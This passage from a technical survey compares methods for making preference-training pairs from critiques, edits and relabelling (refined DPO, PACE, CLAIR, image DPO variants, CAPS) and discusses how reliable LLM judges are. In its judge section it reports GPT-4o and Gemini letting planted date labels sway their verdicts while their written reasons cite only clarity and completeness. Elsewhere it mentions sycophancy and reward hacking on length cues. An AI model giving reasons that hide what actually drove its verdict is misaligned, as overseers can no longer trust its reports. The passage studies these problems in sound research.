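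Let $\rho_r$ and $\rho_o$ be the student's log-probability ratios for the revised and original answers, defined as in ordinary DPO. The student's implied probability that the revision is better is

$$\hat p = \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_r - \rho_o)\big)$$

Refined DPO compares this with $\tau$, the probability according to the external reward model. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = -\big[\tau \log \hat p + (1-\tau)\log(1-\hat p)\big]$$

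The first term is the ordinary DPO loss with the revision as the chosen answer, and the second is the same loss with the labels swapped. If $\tau$ is 1, only the first term remains. If $\tau$ is 0, the original answer becomes the chosen one.

Gallego proposes two ways to set $\tau$, one of which divides the revision's score by the sum of the two scores. For example, scores of 4 for the revision and 1 for the original give $\tau = 0.8$. The loss is then lowest when $\hat p$ is also 0.8, which corresponds to a scaled margin of about 1.39. Training widens the margin when it is below that value and narrows it when it is above. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point, because a wider margin always lowers its loss.

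The other way sets $\tau$ to 1 if the revision scores higher and to 0 if it scores lower. Gallego discarded ties and used this version in every experiment, so the more interesting version, with a stopping point, was not tested. The new loss therefore had the same effect as relabelling the pairs and running ordinary DPO. RPO relabels its image pairs in much the same way.

In the safety experiment, GPT-3.5 scored each answer 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. The wifi pair would be kept, since the revision scores 1 and the original 0. If the revision had added a legal warning but still named the app, both answers would score 0 and the pair would be dropped. Chacón Menke and Tan saw this sort of failure in Llama-3.1, which often noticed the harm but, instead of removing it, added a warning. A pair is flipped only when the revision turns a safe answer into an unsafe one.

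About 18% of Mixtral's revisions failed the safety check. Ordinary DPO treats these as chosen answers, which teaches the student to imitate unsafe text. The training set had 478 combinations of a jailbreak and a harmful question, and the test set had 52 new ones. The average safety scores were:

| Training | OpenHermes 7B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Supervised, on the preferred answers only | 0.46 | 0.40 |
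| DPO | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Refined DPO | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Most of the gain came from training on pairs in the first place. Checking the labels added 0.04 for one student and 0.10 for the other, or about two and five of the 52 test prompts.

The large gap between supervised training and DPO conflicts with Hugging Face's result, where the pairs made no difference. The amount of data may explain this. Hugging Face had already fine-tuned its model on thousands of revisions before using any pairs, while Gallego's students had only a few hundred examples. With so little data, showing the student what to avoid may help a lot.

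GPT-3.5 also graded the final safety test, so some of refined DPO's lead could be overfitting to that scorer. A second experiment is less exposed to this problem because GPT-4 graded the results in addition to Mixtral, the scorer. In that experiment, Gallego trained a student to remain a neutral assistant when a prompt told it to play a character. GPT-4 gave the top mark to 82.6% of refined DPO's answers, compared with 76.5% of DPO's.

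A third experiment targeted sycophancy in feedback on users' arguments. The student's objectivity score rose from 2.5 before training to 4.4 with DPO and 4.7 with refined DPO. But GPT-4's rating of the feedback's overall quality fell from 4.60 to 4.10 out of 5 under both methods. Checking the labels for objectivity did not prevent this drop.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They date from early 2024, and the students had 7 to 11 billion parameters.

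*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) extends the pipeline from one revision to a chain of them. A language model writes feedback on an answer and refines it, then a language model acting as judge compares the new version with the old. This repeats for up to ten rounds, as long as the judge prefers the new version. Because the judge preferred each revision in the resulting chain to the version before it, a single prompt can supply several preference pairs.

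### Correcting wrong solutions in mathematics

Maths problems with known answers provide a more reliable check than a model's opinion. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used such problems for PACE, which builds preference pairs from a policy's own mistakes.

In PACE, the policy writes two solutions to a problem, and a program checks their final answers. If both are right, PACE discards them. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary preference pair. If both are wrong, PACE gives the policy the problem, one of its failed attempts and the correct final answer, and asks for a correct solution. The corrected solution becomes the chosen output, and a failed attempt becomes the rejected one.

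A model that has been told the answer can easily write nonsense that ends in the right number. PACE therefore removes the final answer from the corrected solution and has the model finish it from the reasoning alone. If the model doesn't arrive at the known answer again, PACE discards the solution.

The PACE paper says that the policy must identify where its attempt went wrong, but the prompt in its appendix tells the model not to explain the mistake. PACE therefore produces no written critique, like CLAIR, which also revises answers without one. The published algorithm rejects the failed attempt to which the policy assigns the higher probability, which may not be the attempt the policy was shown. Some pairs may therefore contain a correction and a failed attempt that it was not written to correct.

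The usual alternative is to keep sampling until a correct solution turns up. Rao and colleagues argue that this becomes less reliable on hard problems. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the policy solves a problem properly, and $\epsilon$ the probability that a flawed solution passes the check anyway. The share of passing solutions that are flawed is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

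With $\epsilon$ at 5%, this is about 5% for a problem the policy solves half the time, but 49% for one it solves one time in twenty.

Three mathematicians with PhDs checked this by reading solutions that had passed. They found flaws in 28% of the passing solutions when two attempts were enough to produce one pass and one failure, and in 49% when it took five to eight attempts. The trend supports the argument, but 28% is already high, and PACE's ordinary pairs come from the two-attempt problems.

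Rao and colleagues compared PACE with DPO on sampled solutions over four rounds of training, each using 40,000 problems. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | DPO, 2 samples | DPO, 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

PACE roughly matches or beats using 16 samples while processing each problem four to five times faster. Using two samples takes about as much compute as PACE, and adding corrections raises the score by only 0.5 to 0.9 points. Scores varied by up to 0.7 points between training runs, so the benefit of correcting mistakes is small and not very certain.

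Ablations of PACE on Llama-3.1-8B show that corrections can easily do harm. Without the check on the reasoning, the score fell from 22.2 to 21.0, below the 21.7 from making no corrections. When the policy saw the known answer but not its failed attempt, the score was 18.0, close to the untrained model's. Rao and colleagues think that seeing the error stops the model from just rationalising the answer. Seeing the error may also keep the correction close to the original, so that the two differ mainly in the mistake.

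Supervised training on the corrected solutions alone gave a score of 11.0, far below the untrained model's. As in Gallego's safety experiment, including the rejected output mattered a great deal.

PACE was also fairly robust to errors in the answer key. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the known answers with "0" and measured how often each method produced a solution that matched a false answer. The rate was 28.1% for the 16-sample method and 4.9% for PACE. After four rounds, PACE scored 20.4 and the 16-sample method 19.1. The two-sample method matched false answers slightly less often than PACE, at 4.3%, but its score fell to 12.7, so avoiding false matches can't fully explain PACE's result. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to too few useful pairs.

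All of this depends on having a final answer to check against, which a request for relationship advice or a short story doesn't have. Rao and colleagues tested PACE's training only on mathematics.

### How the text methods differ

| Method | Who criticises | Who edits | Whose output is rejected | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues | The model itself | The same model | One of two fresh answers from the model trained on the revisions | A feedback model's comparison |
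| Open-model version, Hugging Face | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct's first answer | The order of writing: the revision always wins |
| Refined DPO, Gallego | Mixtral, the teacher | Mixtral | Mixtral's first answer, or its revision if the pair is flipped | An external reward model |
| *Refine-n-Judge* | A language model | A language model | The previous answer in the chain | A language model acting as judge |
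| PACE, Rao and colleagues | Nobody, in writing | The policy | The policy's own wrong solution | The known answer, plus a check on the reasoning for corrections |

The fourth column matters because DPO makes the rejected output less likely. In refined DPO, that output comes from Mixtral, so the student may be learning to avoid mistakes it would never have made. PACE uses the policy's own mistakes. Bai and colleagues likewise took both answers in each comparison from the model they were about to train, because they suspected this would work better. Replacing PACE's rejected solutions with random ones lowered the score on Llama-3.1-8B from 22.2 to 19.8, which offers some support for the idea.

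## Does correcting one output teach more than choosing between two?

Editing an output takes more work than sampling two and having a judge pick the better one. The usual argument for editing is that it helps with credit assignment, which means working out which part of an output earned its label. A careful edit leaves most of the output unchanged, so the policy learns from fewer differences than it would with two independent outputs.

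### Which difference explains the label?

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu et al., 2024) illustrates the argument with a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to judge how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" was to the table, and it counted two Paris restaurants in one line and three in the next. GPT-4-turbo then revised the answer, correcting the two to a three and keeping the outline. A second, independent answer from Llama might also have had the right count, but it could have differed in length, layout and conclusion too, and the policy could then have lowered its DPO loss by copying any of those differences.

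Even this revision changed more than the count. GPT-4-turbo also dropped a question from the end of the answer and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. It was told to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, so some padding is unsurprising. A policy trained on this pair could still learn from the wrong difference, though the pair has fewer differences than two separately written answers would.

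In image data, the chosen output may also be worse in some respect that matters, as when a beautiful picture that ignores half the prompt beats a plain one that follows it. In *ViPO*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five scorers on the second version of Pick-a-Pic. All five gave the same image the higher score in only 20.79% of pairs. Five coin tosses would all match 6.25% of the time, so the scorers agree more often than chance, but still not often. Some of the disagreement probably comes from errors in the scorers, so the figure doesn't directly measure how often good qualities conflict.

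A large dataset solves part of the credit-assignment problem without any editing. If backgrounds vary at random, a blue sky appears in the chosen image about as often as in the rejected one, and its influence averages out over thousands of pairs. In that case, editing reduces the amount of data needed but doesn't change what the policy eventually learns.

Averaging doesn't help when an irrelevant feature correlates with the label, as length often does. A workshop version of D'Oosterlinck et al.'s *Anchored Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* uses the term "reward hacking" for learning from such superficial cues. Editing removes a cue only if the editor keeps that feature the same in both answers. If the editor lengthens every answer, length predicts the label perfectly.

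The difference between two answers can also be made clearer without editing. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, start from a written quality standard and generate prompts and answers around it. They keep the prompts where meeting the standard also raises the score from a judge that isn't given the standard, then favour pairs whose difference in quality matches it. Training on 20,000 of these pairs gave better results on four benchmarks than training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs.

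### How shared parts cancel

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-probability ratios, $\rho_w - \rho_l$. A language model's log-probability for an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$. If two answers share their first 50 tokens, the first 50 terms cancel exactly. After the first difference, the terms for matching words cancel only roughly, because those words follow different text.

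In *Di3PO*, Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for images. The Diffusion-DPO margin, $g_w - g_l$, comes from the squared errors in denoising the two images, which are summed over the parts of each image. Standard implementations add the same noise to both images, so any region the two share stays identical in the noisy versions.

Suppose an editor adds dust to a refrigerator and leaves the kitchen floor untouched. If the policy gets better at denoising the floor, $g_w$ and $g_l$ rise by about the same amount, and the loss hardly changes. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the dust. The two increases don't cancel exactly, because the model uses the whole image to denoise each part, so the dust can affect its predictions for the floor.

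Li and colleagues did nearly the opposite by keeping the chosen images in their dataset but shuffling the rejected ones, so that a rejected image usually belonged to another prompt. Trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 quickly became overconfident and overfitted. It learned to reproduce the chosen images but learned little about what separated them from the rejected ones. This is an extreme case, since two independent images for the same prompt have much more in common, but it shows that an obvious difference between images isn't necessarily useful for training.

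### The CLAIR experiment

To test their editing method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four sets of answer pairs from 32,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The sets differ in whether both answers have the same source and in what determines the label, the two criteria *DCRM* (2025) uses to classify preference data.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Token overlap | Edit distance in characters |
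|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions (CLAIR) | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | The better of two answers from Llama | The worse one | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two answers from other models | The worse one | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger model preferred | A fresh answer from GPT-4-turbo | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens that the two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. The revisions are closest to their originals on both measures, but an edit of more than 1,100 characters is hard to call "minimal". Two samples from Llama share nearly as much vocabulary as an answer and its revision.

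GPT-4-turbo picked the chosen answers in the on-policy set. The off-policy set reused judgements that came with UltraFeedback, and a model weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of its chosen answers. After the team removed badly formatted outputs and revisions that changed the length too much, each set had between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs.

They then trained Llama on each set with five different losses. Four were contrastive, meaning they compare the chosen answer with the rejected one: DPO, a paired version of KTO, and two versions of the team's own APO, which also controls whether each answer becomes more or less likely. The fifth was supervised training on the chosen answers alone. Each run made 18 passes over the data and saved a checkpoint after every pass.

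The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version, which has different questions. The table gives the gains in percentage points for the loss that produced the best checkpoint on the June questions. The last column is the gain in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses without an answer key.

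| Dataset | Loss | June, best checkpoint | June, average | August, best checkpoint | August, average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions (CLAIR) | APO-zero | 7.65 | 2.93 | 5.95 | 4.39 | 5.08 |
| On-policy judge | APO-zero | 4.65 | 0.02 | 5.35 | 2.19 | 5.51 |
| Off-policy judge | APO-down | 2.70 | 0.64 | 4.80 | 3.52 | 2.40 |
| Stronger model preferred | Supervised | 2.45 | 0.49 | 5.05 | 2.73 | 6.99 |

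The comparison between revisions and GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers best supports the credit-assignment argument. In both sets, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answer and Llama wrote the rejected one, so the main difference is whether GPT-4-turbo started from Llama's text. On the June questions, the best checkpoint trained on revisions beat the best one trained on fresh answers by 3.35 to 9.35 points under all four contrastive losses. Training on fresh answers with any of these losses made Llama worse than it was before. Training Llama to imitate the same answers improved it, so the answers themselves weren't bad. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers differ from Llama's in so many stylistic ways that Llama can learn to tell them apart without learning what makes one better.

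The evidence that revising beats judging is weaker. Revisions led the on-policy judge's pairs by 3 points on the June questions but by only 0.6 on the August ones. On AlpacaEval, the judge's pairs led by 0.4 points in the table and by more with APO-down, where they gained 7.63. With ordinary DPO, the judge's pairs did better on all three tests. On the June questions, they gained 4.00 points and the revisions gained 0.55, probably because DPO doesn't ensure that the chosen answer becomes more likely.

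Taking the best of 18 checkpoints also inflates the score when the same test questions are used to pick the checkpoint. The June test has 988 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a run whose scores vary more between checkpoints is more likely to have a lucky high. Averages over all 18 checkpoints are less affected by this, and they show a smaller but more believable advantage than the headline figure. When each dataset is paired with the loss that gives it the best average, revisions lead the on-policy judge by 1.33 points on both the June and August questions.

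Trivia questions account for most of the June lead. The model trained on revisions answered about 30 more questions correctly than the one trained on the judge's pairs, and about 18 of these were trivia. It did worse on reading comprehension (58.7% against 64.3%) and on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (39.0% against 42.0%). Its MMLU score was also below the untrained model's 43.7%. The lead doesn't look like a general improvement in reasoning or correctness.

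The two datasets also differ in which model wrote the chosen answers. GPT-4-turbo wrote them in the revision set, but in the on-policy set it only picked between answers that Llama had written. The revisions could therefore have helped because they contained better writing and knowledge from a stronger model, whether or not they made credit assignment easier. A fifth dataset, in which Llama revised its own answers, would have separated the two explanations.

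CLAIR doesn't test whether criticism helps, either. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to reason in writing before it revised an answer, but they used no separate critic and didn't try revisions without the reasoning. They also prompted the judge to reason in writing. The experiment is evidence about editing, so including a critic in a critique-and-edit pipeline still needs some other justification.

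### Matched pairs of images

Text in pictures makes a convenient test because a misspelled word is a small, clear fault that software can detect. To build a pair, Reddy and colleagues took a word such as "TASTE" and had a program corrupt about a fifth of its letters, giving "TASTN". A language model described a background, and an image generator, Imagen 3, drew one wide picture with that background in both panels, the correct word on the left and the misspelling on the right. They cut the picture in half, using the left side as the chosen image and the right as the rejected one. The spelling determined the label, so they didn't need a reward model.

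A vision-language model checked that the backgrounds matched, but its prompt included an example in which a pair passed despite slightly different background colours. Reddy and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call it "pixel-perfect".

They trained SDXL on 300 of these pairs and tested it on 2,000 new prompts, using text-recognition software to read the words in the images:

| Training of SDXL | Word error rate | Correct substrings |
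|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.062 |
| Supervised, on the chosen images only | 0.72 | 0.061 |
| DPO, different backgrounds | 0.74 | 0.046 |
| DPO, matching backgrounds | 0.65 | 0.095 |

This experiment tests credit assignment more directly than the CLAIR experiment does. SDXL's spelling improved after training on pairs with matching backgrounds and got slightly worse after training on pairs with different backgrounds. Supervised training on the chosen images had no effect, so imitation of Imagen 3 doesn't explain the gain. But the paper gives few details of how the pairs with different backgrounds were made, and 300 pairs may be too few for irrelevant differences to average out. Misspelling is also an unusually local fault, whereas a bad composition or an unconvincing mood can't be confined to one part of a picture.

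*D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025) made matched pairs for broader faults, such as a monkey that should be eating a sandwich but isn't. The method needs two images for the same prompt, one that follows it well and one that follows it badly. The generator starts again from the random noise that produced the bad image, so the overall scene tends to stay the same. At every denoising step, it takes some of its internal features from the good image, but only in the area where the requested objects appear. The bad image is then paired with the result, which looks like the same image with its main fault corrected.

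Hu and colleagues say ordinary image editing can't supply such pairs because their version of DPO trains on the denoising steps that produced a picture, and an edited picture has no record of those steps. RPO doesn't have this problem because its loss adds fresh noise to the finished picture.

They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 40 prompts from each of three templates and tested it on 40 new prompts from the same template. The measure was CLIPScore, which rates how well an image matches its prompt:

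| Prompt template | Untrained | DPO, ordinary pairs | DPO, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal doing something | 0.3725 | 0.3733 | 0.3758 |
| An object's colour and material | 0.3396 | 0.3407 | 0.3446 |
| The position of two objects | 0.3213 | 0.3230 | 0.3276 |

Matched pairs raised CLIPScore about four times as much as ordinary pairs did on each template, but the gain was still only 1% to 2% of the score. CLIPScore was also the training reward, so some of the gain could be overfitting to it. However, on all three templates, 22 human raters also preferred the images from the model trained on matched pairs.

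The largest gains come from Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*. They changed both the image and its caption. For example, a picture of a red ball and a blue cube becomes one of a blue ball and a red cube, and the caption is changed to match. Their pipeline made 94,502 edited images from 57,474 originals, and a vision-language model filtered out failed edits by answering questions about the images.

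Each picture is now right for its own caption and wrong for the other one. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two images and $a$ and $b$ their captions, and let $g(A,a)$ be the policy's advantage over the reference model in denoising $A$ when it is given $a$. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO compares the two images under a single caption and tries to increase $g(A,a) - g(B,a)$. The new method keeps the image fixed, compares the captions, and does this in both directions:

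$$g(A,a) - g(A,b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(B,b) - g(B,a)$$

If the policy gets better at denoising image $A$ whatever the caption, the ordinary margin grows but the two new margins don't. The policy can therefore lower the loss only by connecting the image with the caption, not by using a feature of the image alone, such as a trace left by the editor.

Liu and colleagues also gave the edited region twice the weight of the rest of the picture, except in pairs about counting or position. They trained SDXL in several ways and measured how well it handled prompts with multiple objects and attributes:

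| Training of SDXL | T2I-CompBench | GenEval | Counting, within GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.57 | 53.29 | 42 |
| Supervised | 43.34 | 52.29 | 37 |
| Images compared under one caption | 45.58 | 53.00 | 15 |
| Both directions | 53.10 | 60.71 | 52 |
| Both directions, with region weights | 54.37 | 62.14 | 56 |

Comparing only the images under one caption barely helped overall, and it made counting much worse. Perhaps the policy learned to favour a certain number of objects regardless of the prompt, which the two-way comparison of images and captions would have penalised. Comparing only captions did far worse, scoring 13.48 on T2I-CompBench.

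These results show a good deal about how to use an edited pair, but they don't show that editing beats sampling, because Liu and colleagues never trained on unmatched images. The T2I-CompBench scores are also in some doubt, because the main text lists that benchmark's test set among the sources of training captions, while the appendix lists its training set. If the main text is right, the model saw test prompts during training. GenEval wouldn't have this problem, and the gain there is nearly as large.

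### When a rejected output is right for another prompt

A picture of an old refrigerator full of food is wrong for a prompt that asks for an empty one, but it would suit a prompt that asks for a full one. Many rejected texts would also suit a different prompt. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for exactly two bullet points. A good answer with three bullets should lose to a corrected version, but three bullets would be fine for other prompts. An ordinary correction pair records only that the answer lost, so the policy may learn to avoid that kind of answer everywhere.

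To solve this, they add a second pair. A teacher model, Gemini, writes a new prompt that the failed answer would satisfy, such as one asking for three bullets. Under this prompt, the failed answer becomes the chosen one and the correction becomes the rejected one. The DPO loss stays the same.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, first answered 2,000 prompts three times each. When an answer met only some of a prompt's requirements, Gemini wrote a hint about what to fix, and Qwen corrected its own answer. This first stage, a small critique-and-edit pipeline, produced 1,443 ordinary pairs. Gemini then found 282 failed answers that could also supply a reverse pair.

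To see what the policy had learned, Wang and colleagues compared implicit rewards, which measure how much more likely training made each answer, on 146 new pairs of answers. Under the original prompts, the policy trained on ordinary pairs alone gave the corrected answer the higher reward 99.3% of the time. Under the new prompts, where the failed answer was the right one, it gave that answer the higher reward only 6.8% of the time. Implicit rewards start at zero, so this bias toward the corrected answer came from training on the correction pairs, not from Qwen's original behavior.

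Adding the reverse pairs raised the figure from 6.8% to 62.3%, with no loss under the original prompts. Repeating 282 ordinary pairs instead had no effect. The figure reached 32.9% when the reverse prompts mechanically altered the broken requirement without describing what the failed answer had achieved. With new prompts from another teacher model, Kimi-K2.6, it rose from 9.3% to 61.6%. Gemini's labels also seem sound, since human annotators checked 100 of its pairs and agreed with the reverse preference in all of them.

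Even so, 62.3% isn't far above the 50% expected by chance, and the average difference in reward under the new prompts was almost zero. The reverse pairs mostly cancelled a harmful preference and did much less to create the right one.

The effect on ordinary use was smaller but visible. On the third turn of a multilingual conversation test, Qwen scored 69.5 before training, 66.1 after training on ordinary pairs and 70.5 with the reverse pairs added. Training on ordinary pairs also lengthened its average answer on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 1,584 tokens to 5,920. With the reverse pairs added, the average was 2,565. The IFBench scores are less clear. At the main checkpoint, Qwen scored 35.5 with the reverse pairs and 34.4 without them, but an earlier checkpoint trained on ordinary pairs alone scored 36.2.

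Reverse pairs are possible only for some mistakes. Wang and colleagues excluded unsafe answers and answers with factual, mathematical or logical errors, and they could use only 282 of the 2,428 answers that had met at least half of their requirements. Most of the usable mistakes concerned format, structure or required words. An answer that miscounts the Paris restaurants would have to stay rejected, because two would be the wrong number under any prompt that doesn't misstate the facts.

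## Does the critique explain why one output is preferred?

Zhao and colleagues compare a reward model's score to an exam mark without comments, and a critique to a teacher's comments on what went wrong. But RPO doesn't give the policy the critiques, so any gain in transparency benefits only the people who inspect the data.

An auditor can use a stored critique to see what the critic found and compare that with what the editor changed. In RPO, however, the critique doesn't explain why one output was labeled as preferred.

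### What a stored critique shows

Suppose LLaVA-Critic wrote that the refrigerator is too clean and isn't empty. An auditor can check the original image to see whether that's true, then check whether ControlNet added dust, removed the food or repainted the kitchen in the edited one. This is easier for text, because a program can list every word that changed.

Mistakes also become traceable. The editor is at fault if the instructions include dust and the new fridge is spotless, and the instruction writer is at fault if they include old food in a fridge that should be empty. An auditor could also search the critiques to count the pairs that concern, say, badly drawn hands. Neither tracing mistakes nor searching by topic is possible with just two independent samples and a pair of scores.

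### How relabelling breaks the link

All of that concerns how the edited image came about. The label comes from ImageReward, which never sees the critique.

ImageReward scored the edited image higher in about 60% of Zhao and colleagues' test cases. The critique and the label agree in those pairs, but the critique may not be the reason for the label. For example, ImageReward may have scored the edited image of the dusty fridge higher because the edit also happened to warm the colours.

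In the other 40%, the critique supports the image that lost. The dataset then pairs a complaint that the fridge is too clean with a label that marks the clean fridge as better. Either the edit failed and the flipped label is right, or ImageReward misjudged a good edit and the label is wrong. To find out, someone has to compare the two images, which is the same work as auditing an ordinary reward-model label. Although RPO documents how its images were produced, its labels are about as opaque as the ones it was meant to improve on.

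### Alternatives to relabelling

One alternative is to always label the edited output as preferred, as Hugging Face did with text. The critique then explains the label, but the label is wrong whenever the edit fails. Another is to drop the pairs whose labels RPO would flip, which keeps only those where the reward model also scores the edited output higher.

Zhao and colleagues' main experiments don't compare these options, but some arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Let $p$ be the share of edits that really improve the image, and $a$ the share of pairs in which the reward model picks the better image. Assume that it is equally accurate on good and bad edits. It prefers the edited image when it recognises a good edit or misjudges a bad one, so

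$$pa + (1-p)(1-a) = 0.6$$

For each value of $a$, this fixes $p$, and with it the share of correct labels under each policy:

| Reward model's accuracy | Edits that help | Correct labels if we trust every edit | Correct labels if we relabel | Correct labels if we drop flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 75% | 70% | 88% |
| 80% | 67% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 63% | 63% | 90% | 94% |

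Relabelling is better than trusting the edits only if the reward model is right more than about 72% of the time. That isn't a safe assumption for every kind of fault, because the scorers Hong and colleagues tested rated an intact image above a visibly defective one at most 68% of the time. Dropping the flipped pairs gives the cleanest labels in every row, but it discards 40% of the data, including useful failures, and which pairs remain still depends on the reward model's preferences.

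A third option is to have a judge check for the specific fault. A vision-language model could determine whether each fridge is empty, which would give the label a reason that anyone can verify. But an edit can empty the fridge and also warp its door, so somebody still has to judge the whole picture.

### Can a judge explain its own label?

If a language model did the relabelling instead of a reward model, it could write down its reasons, but they wouldn't be reliable.

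In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare pairs of answers, and added a sentence claiming that one answer dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, so at least 30 of its verdicts depended on the labels. Neither model mentioned the labels in its written reasons, which cited clarity and completeness.

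The size of the effect varied a lot, and Gemini's shift on short stories was only 4 points, which could be noise. A judge told that an answer is 75 years old might reasonably treat it as possibly out of date, but then it should have given that as its reason.

A judge can also pick the right winner for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tests this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two answers and wrote down why they preferred one. When the judge picked the same answer as the person, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one illustration, the judge prefers the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and calls both factually correct, although the human critic had found historical errors in the worse one. The same models rarely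 reached a correct answer to a maths problem through bad reasoning, but a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing.

"Flawed" here means too unlike the human's critique, so a good reason that the annotator didn't think of could count against the judge. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It split human critiques into separate points and counted how many each of 19 models recovered when it could list five reasons. The best models recovered about 40%.

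In one of their examples, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that people preferred, but for different reasons. o3 cited the other answer's failure to keep to the limit or name the game. o3-mini cited the preferred answer's emojis and its heading, which claimed that the adverts were under 100 characters. In a dataset that stored only the verdicts, the two judges would look equally good.

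Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The share of human points it recovered fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons in which it praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the training also rewarded reasons that matched the human ones, recovery rose to 37%. This judge was also more accurate, averaging 84.6% on two benchmarks for judges compared with 80.3%, and a policy trained against it scored 69.1% on creative writing instead of 62.0%.

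Training can improve a judge's reasons, and it seems worth the effort. But this training needs human-written reasons, and on the separate creative-writing test set it barely raised recovery, from the untrained judge's 24% to 25%. Agreement with people also can't show that a judge's stated reasons determined its choice, since it might list excellent reasons and still have decided based on a date label.

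A critique written before an edit has an advantage over these after-the-fact reasons because the edit follows from it, but the critique doesn't explain the label.

### Testing whether a criterion accounts for a preference

In Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis (CAPS), Wang and colleagues build preference pairs around a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". They test the criterion's role with scores rather than relying on a judge's account of its own verdict.

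For each criterion in the general-purpose CAPS dataset, a language model writes ten prompts where the criterion might matter, and a pool of models writes 20 answers to each prompt. Two judges then score every answer from 1 to 10. The criterion judge scores only how well the answer meets the criterion, while the blind judge scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. Each judge scores every answer three times, and CAPS uses the median.

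**The activation test** asks whether the criterion matters for a given prompt. CAPS puts answers with a criterion score above 7 in one group and those below 7 in another, and leaves out the 7s. It then compares the groups' blind scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{meets}} - \bar{s}_{\text{fails}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The denominator is the typical spread of scores within a group. If the groups average 8 and 7 and the spread is 1.25, then $d = 0.8$. CAPS keeps the prompt if $d$ is between 0.5 and 2. A request for a poem would probably fall below that range if the criterion were about citing legal sources. A very high $d$ often means the difference is too obvious to teach much, as when the failing answers are in the wrong language.

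**The attribution ratio** is a check on individual pairs. Let $\Delta_A$ be the chosen answer's lead on the criterion, and $\Delta_B$ its lead in the blind scores. Then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

Suppose one answer cites its sources well and another barely does, with criterion scores of 9 and 4 and blind scores of 8 and 6. The gaps are 5 and 2, so the ratio is $5/5 = 1.0$ and CAPS keeps the pair. If the criterion scores are instead 8 and 6 and the blind scores are 9 and 4, the gaps are 2 and 5. The ratio is then $2/5 = 0.4$, which is below the cut-off of 0.6, so CAPS discards the pair. Something other than the sources, perhaps a rambling style, must explain much of the difference in quality.

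CAPS also discards any pair in which the answer that meets the criterion has the lower blind score. RPO would flip such a pair.

A ratio of 1.0 does not establish that the criterion explains the preference, because the formula only compares the sizes of two gaps. If the well-sourced answer is also much clearer, its lead of 2 in overall quality could come entirely from the clarity, and the ratio would still be 1.0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge some of this, and use the ratio to rank pairs rather than to measure what proportion of a preference the criterion explains.

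CAPS ranks the surviving pairs by $\text{AR} \times \Delta_B$, which always equals the smaller of the two gaps, so attribution affects the ranking less than one might expect. Both pairs above would get a ranking score of 2, and only the cut-off separates them. The cut-off rarely applies, because under the default settings the criterion gap is at least 2 and the blind gap is at most 5. It can only remove pairs with a criterion gap of 2 or 3 and a blind gap near the maximum.

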